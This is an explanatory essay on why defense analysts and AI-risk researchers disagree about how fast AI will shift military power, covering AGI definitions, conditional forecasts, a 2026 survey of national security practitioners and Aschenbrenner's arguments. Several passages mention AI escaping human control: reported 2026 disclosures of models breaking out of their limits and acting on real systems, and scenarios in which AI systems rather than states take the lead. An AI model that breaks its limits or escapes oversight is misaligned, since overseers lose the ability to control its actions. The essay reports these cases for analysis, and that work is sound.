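# Why defense analysts and AI-risk researchers disagree about how fast AI will change military power

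## The question and the two groups

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI), and few people who study the subject doubt that they will use more of it. The disagreement is about how fast and how much AI will change military power. Many defense analysts expect it to shift the balance of power over decades, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and their opponents keep finding countermeasures. Many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect a far more sudden change, in which the first state, company or AI system with abilities well beyond the human range could gain an overwhelming lead within a few years or less.

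Two publications from 2025 show how far apart these expectations are. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published in November, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) assumed for the sake of argument that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. Weisiger concluded that the first country to have it would gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than people expect when they ignore the realities of war. Eight months earlier, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. They thought a nation that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research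 nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

A reader could accept both claims despite their apparent contradiction, because they concern different machines and Hendrycks and colleagues add the condition that only one country has the machine. Some disagreement remains, since Weisiger holds that even a perfect intelligence would lose a good share of its contests against opponents who take care to be unpredictable.

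### What the terms mean

The term "AGI" causes the most trouble because researchers define it differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from superintelligence, which they suggest might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. Others merge the two. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, define AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, which covers both. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" as synonyms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in every useful domain. At the other extreme, Rendall and colleagues note that a few scholars believe AGI has already arrived, and some have said so since 2023.

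Using "AGI" this loosely can lead people to disagree only about what the word means. For example, someone who counts the chatbots of 2023 as AGI can accept the sentence "AGI will not soon give anyone a decisive military advantage," because those chatbots haven't given anyone such an advantage. Someone who reserves the word for a vastly superhuman intellect may reject the sentence, even if both people expect the same things from every machine that anyone will ever build.

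The problem appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The editors did not ask for a common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the contributors' dates for its arrival differ widely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects a "digital-only" version by the end of 2027, meaning that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He takes no position on robots. Different definitions presumably explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because a system that met Brundage's standard would seem to satisfy much of Kreps's definition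 too (autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across many domains). Karl Mueller of RAND includes the capacity for self-improvement in his definition and expects no AGI before the 2030s. James Fearon, a political scientist, uses "AGI" to cover everything from present language models to superintelligence, so that his argument will hold for all of them.

Terms for the size of a military lead are just as ambiguous. A *first-mover advantage* is any benefit from reaching a technology before rivals, however small or brief. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in 2014 and defined it as advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic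 advantage* notes that the standard depends on the era, since a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from present and future attacks.

Advocates of racing to AGI often claim less than Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" implies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence as well. Of the two, only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense.

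A person can therefore believe in a first-mover advantage and doubt a decisive one, as Weisiger does, so the adjectives matter. Mitre (2025), in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned that AGI might bring a "significant" first-mover advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry instead about the belief that the advantage would be "overwhelming and enduring", because that belief drives states into a dangerous race. In RAND exercises on how Washington should respond to AGI, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive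 response.

The *gradual view* is that AI will change the military balance over many years, without giving anyone a sudden and lasting lead. The *abrupt view* is that very advanced AI could give whoever has it first an overwhelming military lead within months or a few years.

### From AI research to military power

Before an advance in a laboratory becomes power over a rival state, a whole series of things has to happen:

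1. A developer builds AGI.
2. AGI leads to superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence produces plans, computer code and weapon designs.
4. Armed forces turn these into working equipment, trained units and new ways of fighting.
5. Those forces defeat an adversary that adapts.
6. The victory yields the political result that the victor wanted.

In the abrupt view, most of the speed comes from the step between AGI and superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the reasoning from its proponents' own statements. Once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. Better AI then builds better AI, and if chips or energy run short, AI may help to relieve the shortage by designing faster and more efficient chips. Any gap between the leader and the rest keeps growing,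 so a small early lead could become impossible to close. The leader applies the same research capacity to weapons, developing missile defenses that undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable retaliation, drone swarms, and automated factories. Eventually it can neutralize its opponents with few resources and little risk to itself.

Few proponents of the abrupt view claim that all this would happen overnight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects armed forces without superintelligence to fall hopelessly behind "within a matter of years". Proponents allow for delays, mainly before AGI arrives and while factories get going, but they don't think these would be long enough for rivals to recover.

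Holders of the gradual view expect the long delays to come later, when ideas have to be put into practice. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines that AGI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Somebody would still have to build the factories and settle "a thousand tiny policy decisions", then make thousands more to turn the new weapon into a working part of an armed force. People inside those organizations have different goals and different information, and greater intelligence at the top does not remove the conflict. Mueller likewise assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. Weisiger adds that the enemy adapts and that equipment destroyed by modern firepower has to be replaced. Nuclear weapons would still protect a state's core interests, and a defeated population can still refuse to be governed.

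Much of the disagreement depends on how far AI can increase military power without slow, physical work. Code doesn't have to be manufactured. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company whose new model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. If hacking alone could disarm an opponent, delays in factories and training would matter much less. Otherwise, those who expect abrupt change have to explain how hardware would get built quickly.

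The list also omits who controls the superintelligence. People who expect a dominant state assume that its operators will keep command of the system. Amadori and colleagues find that people who fear human extinction largely agree with this group about the pace of progress but disagree that the operators will keep command. If the second group is right, the AI itself could hold the overwhelming lead, and the country that built it would be among the losers.

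### Dates and consequences

Two people can disagree about when AGI will arrive, or about what will follow once it exists, and evidence on one point may say nothing about the other. "AGI will arrive by 2032" is an unconditional forecast. A *conditional forecast* is an estimate of one event on the assumption that another has happened, for example a decisive strategic advantage within three years of AGI, given that AGI arrives by 2032. The probability that both events happen is the product of the two estimates:

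P(AGI and advantage) = P(AGI) × P(advantage, given AGI)

In a hypothetical example, a skeptic and a believer both give AGI by 2032 a 60% chance. If AGI arrives by then, the skeptic thinks there is a 2% chance that a decisive advantage follows within three years, while the believer thinks there is a 50% chance. Their overall probabilities are therefore 1.2% (0.60 × 0.02) and 30% (0.60 × 0.50), a 25-fold difference despite their identical forecasts for AGI.

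If AGI arrives in 2029 and everyone agrees that it has, the 60% chance of AGI becomes 100%. The skeptic's estimate then rises from 1.2% to 2% and the believer's from 30% to 50%, so the gap between them widens from about 29 percentage points to 48. Rapid progress in AI does not settle this disagreement and may well intensify it. The result is different for someone who doubts AGI itself, giving it only a 2.4% chance by 2032, but shares the believer's 50% for what comes next. That person also starts at 1.2% but moves to 50% when AGI arrives.

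A 25-fold difference can also arise without wild disagreement at any one step. Five steps remain in the sequence above after AGI arrives. If each has an 87% chance of happening in time, given that the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 50%. If each has a 46% chance, it is about 2%. Holders of the abrupt view fairly object that a superintelligence able to design new weapons might also be good at running factories and outguessing generals, so anyone who accepts the early steps should raise their estimates for the later ones. Someone who treats the steps as unrelated will get a total that is too low. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence helps that much at every step.

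Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that included both unconditional and conditional forecasts. In an unconditional forecast, the experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In a conditional one, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. That forecast covers technological progress in general, not its effect on military power.

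### Who holds which view

The foreword to a survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, describes the American conversation about AI as "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". That is a recognizable sketch of two cultures but an unreliable guide to individuals.

Weisiger and Fearon are the clearest academic proponents of the gradual view. Weisiger claims no expertise on whether AGI is near, and Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on when it arrives. Their forecasts are conditional, so a laboratory breakthrough would not by itself refute either of them.

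Hendrycks and colleagues hold the abrupt view, but they also expect rival states to sabotage any project that comes close to a strategic monopoly, and they base their policy proposals on that expectation. Their critics could make more of this, though Hendrycks and colleagues can consistently believe both that sole possession of superintelligence would give a state overwhelming power and that no state is likely to achieve it.

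RAND, which has advised the US military since the 1940s, has researchers on several sides of this debate. Mitre and Predd explain that its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which dates from December 2023, accepts human-level or better AI as a technically credible possibility because assuming otherwise would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt" on the day it arrived. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't require accepting the abrupt view. The initiative also published Fearon's argument that a sudden wonder weapon is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, recommend making the country resilient however AGI develops.

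Ben Zweibelson writes from the military side but sides with the AI-risk researchers in expecting rapid change. In an article for Marine Corps University Press, he predicts AI beyond human ability within a decade, with immediate and total disruption of strategy, and sees no way for a rival to regain military parity once another country has won the race. In the war he imagines, the AI attacks a society's shared sense of what is real, and the soldiers never leave their barracks. The speed he predicts depends heavily on his definition of AGI, which already includes superintelligence, so the step from one to the other takes no time. The article offers little explanation of how the remaining steps would happen so fast.

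Some AI-risk researchers also share the defense analysts' doubts. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the 2026 article on the AI race with a third author, take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously but doubt that racing would be worthwhile. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they point out that robotics is advancing comparatively slowly while military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and that rivals could steal the leading models or sabotage the project.

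Other AI researchers doubt the premise. Amadori and colleagues list Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus and François Chollet among those who, in statements up to 2025, expected AGI to take much longer or to require new scientific ideas. Their objection is about timing, so the arrival of AGI could refute it in a way that it could not refute Fearon's. Amadori and colleagues also cite essays in which Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, foresee AI that automates most jobs and speeds up science while the geopolitical order stays broadly in place. They cite Amodei for the abrupt view too, because he has written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one.

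## Timelines in the 2026 survey of national security practitioners

Scholars and executives publish their forecasts about AI, but most officials and officers do not. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, released a survey of 111 people who work on national security. The median respondent expected AGI in 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote up the results, note that this is close to what professional forecasters predict. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks that defense analysts and AI-risk researchers agree about when AGI will arrive, so their dispute may not be only about what AGI will do to military power.

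### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. It recruited people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions (convenience and snowball sampling). All respondents were US-based, and 87% had worked for the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. Among those with government service, 47% had been in the Department of Defense and 36% in the State Department. A few were retired generals or former under secretaries.

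Everyone received the questions on timelines and war, while the sections on cyber, nuclear, and biological and chemical weapons were optional. IST described "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) systems as significantly surpassing humans in all of them. These descriptions are close to the usual meanings of AGI and superintelligence, although "human-level" could mean the level of an expert or of an ordinary person.

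For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would have happened. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 for AGI sees an even chance of it by 2032 and a 10% chance that it will not have arrived by 2050. IST treats the 50% year as the person's best guess.

Seventeen people, 15% of the sample, gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year that came before their 50% year. For these answers, IST kept the middle year and dropped the outer ones from its analysis of ranges. Two more people gave all three years backwards, and IST reversed them. Keeping the 17 middle years was reasonable, but someone who misunderstood the outer years may have misunderstood the middle one too.

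### What the dates mean

By their best guesses, 63% of respondents expected AGI by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The first figure is the share of respondents who thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2032. The probability that the group as a whole would assign to AGI by that year could be much lower than 63%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 63 see a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 and 37 see a 10% chance. The average probability is then about 35% (0.63 × 50% + 0.37 × 10%). If the 63 saw an 80% chance instead, the average would be about 54%. Both groups would produce the same headline, "63 percent by 2032".

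Readers made a similar mistake with a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised IST on its questions. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post presenting the panel, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. Critics pointed out that this was a guess about other people's future opinions, so it couldn't be read as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute changed its wording.

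In the IST survey, the median date for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, six years after the median date for AGI. The median of each respondent's gap between the two was five years. These figures can differ because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. For example, three people might expect AGI in 2030, 2032 and 2040, and superintelligence in 2035, 2038 and 2041, respectively. The median dates are 2032 and 2038, six years apart, but the individual gaps are five, six and one years, with a median of five.

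The five-year figure is more useful because it measures how long individual respondents think the step will take. Five years is short for military procurement but long under the abrupt view, in which most of the speed comes from this step. A rival would have time to steal the leading system or build its own. So a respondent could accept an early date for AGI and still reject the mechanism that is supposed to make the first country's lead overwhelming.

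Twenty respondents said the move to superintelligence would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say whether the 2038 median includes them. If it excludes them, the median for the whole sample is later than 2038.

### Control of AI

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards the high and low ends. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, refers to the 87% of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more.

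Part of the spread may come from the phrase "outside human control", which could describe one runaway program or the end of human authority over AI. Many respondents seem to have meant something milder than the latter. Only 26% saw a chance of at least 10% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Even so, of the 56 who gave both an estimate of the catastrophe risk and a limit on what society should accept, 61% put the risk at or above their limit.

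On the milder reading, the event has already happened. In July and August 2026, several developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models had broken out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21, six days after IST stopped collecting answers, so the 33% figure predates them all.

Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede AGI, and 39% doubted it. Such signs would be especially useful to armed forces that adopt technology slowly.

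### What respondents said about war

When IST asked how AI would reshape conflict, the largest group, 32%, was unsure, even though respondents as a whole had just put dates on AGI with some confidence. Another 23% expected new great-power conflict, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts and 15% expected no significant change.

The survey's answer options concern how often wars happen and who fights them, so they don't distinguish the gradual view from the abrupt one. A person who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others might choose "great-power conflict" because they think rivals would attack before that happened. Someone who expects slow change could choose the same answer because they expect a war over Taiwan.

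In the survey, 54% of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought it would reduce it. Most of the 12% who chose "other" said the effect would depend on several things, including which country held the advantage. In a ranking of military concerns, the erosion of American technological superiority by an adversary's AI came third, after AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command and weapons that kill without human authorization. Of the 42 people who answered the optional nuclear section, 76% expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability. "Affect" could mean anything from better early warning to the loss of a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.

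In a written comment that sounds like the gradual view, one respondent expected the military with "the highest learning rate" to outperform others even if its AI was slightly worse. This fits with the many respondents who blamed procurement and bureaucracy for holding back the use of AI, but it is only one person's comment.

None of the 58 published findings or the additional charts covers a decisive strategic advantage or the speed of a military shift. IST may have asked about these things without publishing the answers, since participants answered more than 70 questions and the report does not include the questionnaire. If IST did not ask, the survey provides information about P(AGI) but almost none about P(advantage, given AGI). The hypothetical skeptic and believer who agreed about AGI but not about its consequences would then give the same answers.

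Oddly, the survey does not test whether decision-makers might treat AI as a "decisive war-winning weapon" in one domain while dismissing it in another, although its introduction warns of this. It could have asked how likely it is that, if one country built AGI first, it could impose its will on every rival within three years.

### Other forecasts

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite two forecasts, which they consulted in August 2026, to support their claim of agreement. One, from the forecasting site Metaculus, concerns "weakly general" AI, apparently a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. The other is the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

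The second comparison was fair at that time, if loose. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The three authors' median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Coding is only part of what AGI would have to do, so those dates were compatible with AGI in the early 2030s. The authors were also very uncertain. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to 2070.

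By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had revised their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

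The AI Futures Model missed badly enough to deserve some suspicion, even though its makers corrected it. They could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had already warned in February that changing one of the model's 33 parameters could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. But simpler extrapolations of recent progress, which leave out most of the model's components, also support the new dates, putting the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

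Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, changed his mind in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his view because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics and because of evidence that it was already accelerating AI research.

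Not everyone in AI has shifted their views that far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about a *software intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI software, without more chips. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that such an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance because he saw too little evidence that the feedback could continue for long with a fixed supply of computing power.

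The table below compares these forecasts with two surveys.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the IST survey | April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median best guess 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
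| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Volunteer AI forecasters | 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 |

The participants volunteered for a yearly forecasting exercise, so they probably follow AI more closely than most people. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI test scores but too low on how much money AI would make.

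The 2047 estimate in the last row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the survey that Rendall and colleagues cite. A journal published it in October 2025, but the researchers answered in 2023. The same survey a year earlier had produced an estimate of 2060, so the estimate fell by 13 years in one year, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The 2047 figure is also calculated differently from IST's 2032. It is the year in which a probability distribution combining everyone's answers reaches 50%, whereas 2032 is the median of the respondents' best guesses.

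The wording of a question affects the answers even more. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. It is hard to see how any occupation could remain impossible to automate for 69 years after machines surpassed people at every task. IST's 2032 date rests on a single question about AGI, so it too could be off by a lot because of the question's wording.

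### Lindsay's estimate of about zero

Some scholars of international security do not think AGI is coming at all. In November 2025, Jon Lindsay, who teaches international affairs and cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, put the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" (*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay 2025). By AGI he meant a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas.

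Lindsay's main reason, which draws on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", is that language models still cannot make real commitments to other people or institutions. In war, sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data, but somebody has to judge what is worth fighting for. Lindsay thinks this judgment remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age. He grants that AI will beat people at many specific tasks, as it does at chess and Go, but sees this as a normal part of the history of machines.

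Events over the following year weakened the comparison with chess. AI systems resolved hundreds of important questions in mathematics and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even the most skeptical computer scientists would have named two signs that it was time to panic, both of which have now occurred: AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium problems.

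None of these systems meets Lindsay's definition, and a proof cannot show that a machine cares about anything. But his estimate of about zero through 2041 requires near-certainty that no method invented in those 16 years will work, which is much harder to defend after 2026. His argument also proves less about military power than he needs, because a government could supply the goals itself and use an indifferent machine to do research, write code and design weapons. Lindsay has a stronger case for doubting that such a machine could replace a commander's judgment. That doubt could be right even if his forecast is wrong, because it concerns what would happen after AGI arrived.

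Several IST respondents shared some of his suspicion. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another said the armed forces can improve their AI without any view on whether AGI is likely, and others said companies bend the definitions to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call these respondents a vocal minority but don't give a number. The questions that asked for a year were optional, so people who thought them meaningless could skip them. If they did, the median of 2032 leaves out some of the strongest doubters.

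### Whether the groups agree on dates

The survey shows that officials with long careers in government, and not only AI companies and the people who worry about them, now expect AGI to arrive early. Whether defense planners in general share this view is a separate question.

More than 93% of the respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Expertise in technology or technology policy was more common (55%) than expertise in defense, command and weapons (35%). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important issue. The respondents also seem to have thought their views differed from their colleagues', since almost all of them agreed that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI.

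The 239 people who declined the invitation could have changed the survey's result. If all 111 respondents gave a date, about 70 of them expected AGI by 2032. The share among everyone invited could then range from 20%, if all those who declined would have named later years, to 88%, if they would all have named 2032 or earlier. Neither extreme is plausible, but the sample can't be used to determine where the true share lies between them. Most defense planners were also never invited.

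Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret the overlap with forecasters as a sign of a leap in AI ability so large that different groups can see it independently. But people who work on AI policy read AI forecasts, so their dates may partly repeat the forecasters' dates. If so, the two sets of dates are not fully independent evidence.

The overlap may also have been brief. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the beginning of April. By August it was November 2027. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In early March, she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), when the latest estimate was already about 12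 hours, up from five. IST's respondents answered during these revisions, and some may since have changed their own dates.

Political scientists show less sign of convergence. In 2025 Sarah Kreps, like Lindsay, did not expect AGI soon. IST knew of no earlier public data on what the national security community as a whole believes about these questions, so there was no baseline for measuring a shift. Short timelines are at least reaching that community's press. In November 2026 the trade publication Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline about experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. A random survey of officers and planners, including those who have never worked on AI, could establish how many of Defense One's readers believe those experts.

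## The case for sudden dominance in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Croxton wrote in Defense One that AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Two earlier works had based forecasts of military power on that loop. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the country leading in superintelligence would gain complete dominance over the rest. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Aschenbrenner describes a race that the United States can win. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one its authors found most plausible, the United States and China both lose to their own AI systems.

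### A hundred million automated researchers

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the claim that AI has to automate only the job of AI researcher. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* in *Situational Awareness* describes this job as reading papers, thinking of questions, running experiments on a computer and interpreting the results, so nobody has to solve robotics or automate a biology laboratory first. Aschenbrenner thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

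To estimate how many such researchers a company could run, he assumed it had tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At mid-2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, so the chips could generate roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the chips could match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. With half the chips set aside for experiments, the rest could run about 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading AI company at the time.

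Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, rather than a millionfold, because they would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Better algorithms had been making AI about three times more efficient each year, or half an order of magnitude. At ten times that pace, a single year would bring five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold gain. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high schooler. He expects this software intelligence explosion to turn AGI into superintelligence within a year or, at most, a few years.

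The intelligence explosion would stall if each discovery made the next one much harder. Aschenbrenner argues that it wouldn't, because algorithms became about 100 times more efficient over four years while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If a 100-fold gain in efficiency also allowed 100 times as much automated research, there would be more than enough researchers to find the next gain. But this comparison leaves out the computing power used for training, which by Aschenbrenner's estimate also grew roughly 100-fold. Progress may have depended more on the extra chips than on the extra people, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips would barely change.

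Aschenbrenner reports a similar objection from a friend, James Bradbury, that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, apparently because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on the wrong problems and didn't know what the companies knew. That is fair, but it doesn't show that chips were unimportant. He also argues that going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million might bring several factors of ten in progress, even if progress then stalled.

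If the last parts of the job proved hard to automate, Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up work 1.5-fold to 2-fold in 2026–27, more than 3-fold a year later and more than 10-fold by 2028–29. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's study of Anthropic falls within the 2026–27 range. That number is shaky, though, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecasts, makes clear. METR measured progress with a combined test score, and under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. AI's share of the acceleration was a guess, and the public version of METR's report omits the evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

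In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines automated researchers developing weapons so quickly that the military inventions of the twentieth century would arrive in less than a decade. An army with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. He thinks the main obstacle to useful robots is software, which automated researchers could fix, so he allows for a few years of delay at most. Robot factories would then let the leading country outproduce its rivals. He expects that country to be able to destroy even an enemy's nuclear forces, and he thinks a lead of a few months might be sufficient if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

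### What the Gulf War shows about a technology gap

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had spent months preparing its positions. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops or fewer, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and aircraft. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

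For a two-year lead to be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the leader's military technology must advance 10 to 15 times as fast as it used to. With a one-year lead, it must advance 20 to 30 times as fast, and with a three-year lead, about 7 to 10 times. The speedup must apply to finished weapons in the hands of trained troops, and not only to designs, because the coalition's lead over Iraq was in weapons it had already fielded.

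Guided bombs worked nearly two decades before the Gulf War made them famous in 1991. According to a paper by Malkasian, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, American forces introduced laser-guided munitions near the end of the Vietnam War and added more in the 1970s and 1980s, but only the Gulf War overturned the view that air power could not be the decisive arm. American Heritage's *From Saigon to Desert Storm* (2026) presents the victory as the result of the US military reinventing itself after Vietnam, which involved more than new equipment.

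The same article also supports Aschenbrenner's side on one point. Few people, even at the Pentagon, expected the Gulf War to be so one-sided. Iraq had 900,000 soldiers, modern fighter planes, missiles and an elaborate air-defense network, and people who looked at those forces badly underestimated what the coalition could do to them. Defense analysts could underestimate the effect of AI in the same way.

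After the Gulf War, some analysts may have made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much technology had changed warfare. The Pentagon's official report described the results as a "military-technological revolution", a conclusion that an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks calls exuberant. Rivals studied the American weapons and narrowed the gap, according to The National Interest's *The War America's Enemies Study That Changed Everything*. Aschenbrenner could answer that this took decades, and that a country with an overwhelming lead needs only a few years to use it. But the coalition used its lead to free Kuwait and then stopped, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years. The war is strong evidence that a military with much better technology already in the field can destroy an army in open desert, but it offers little evidence about how quickly anyone could gain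 such an advantage.

### The month-by-month scenario

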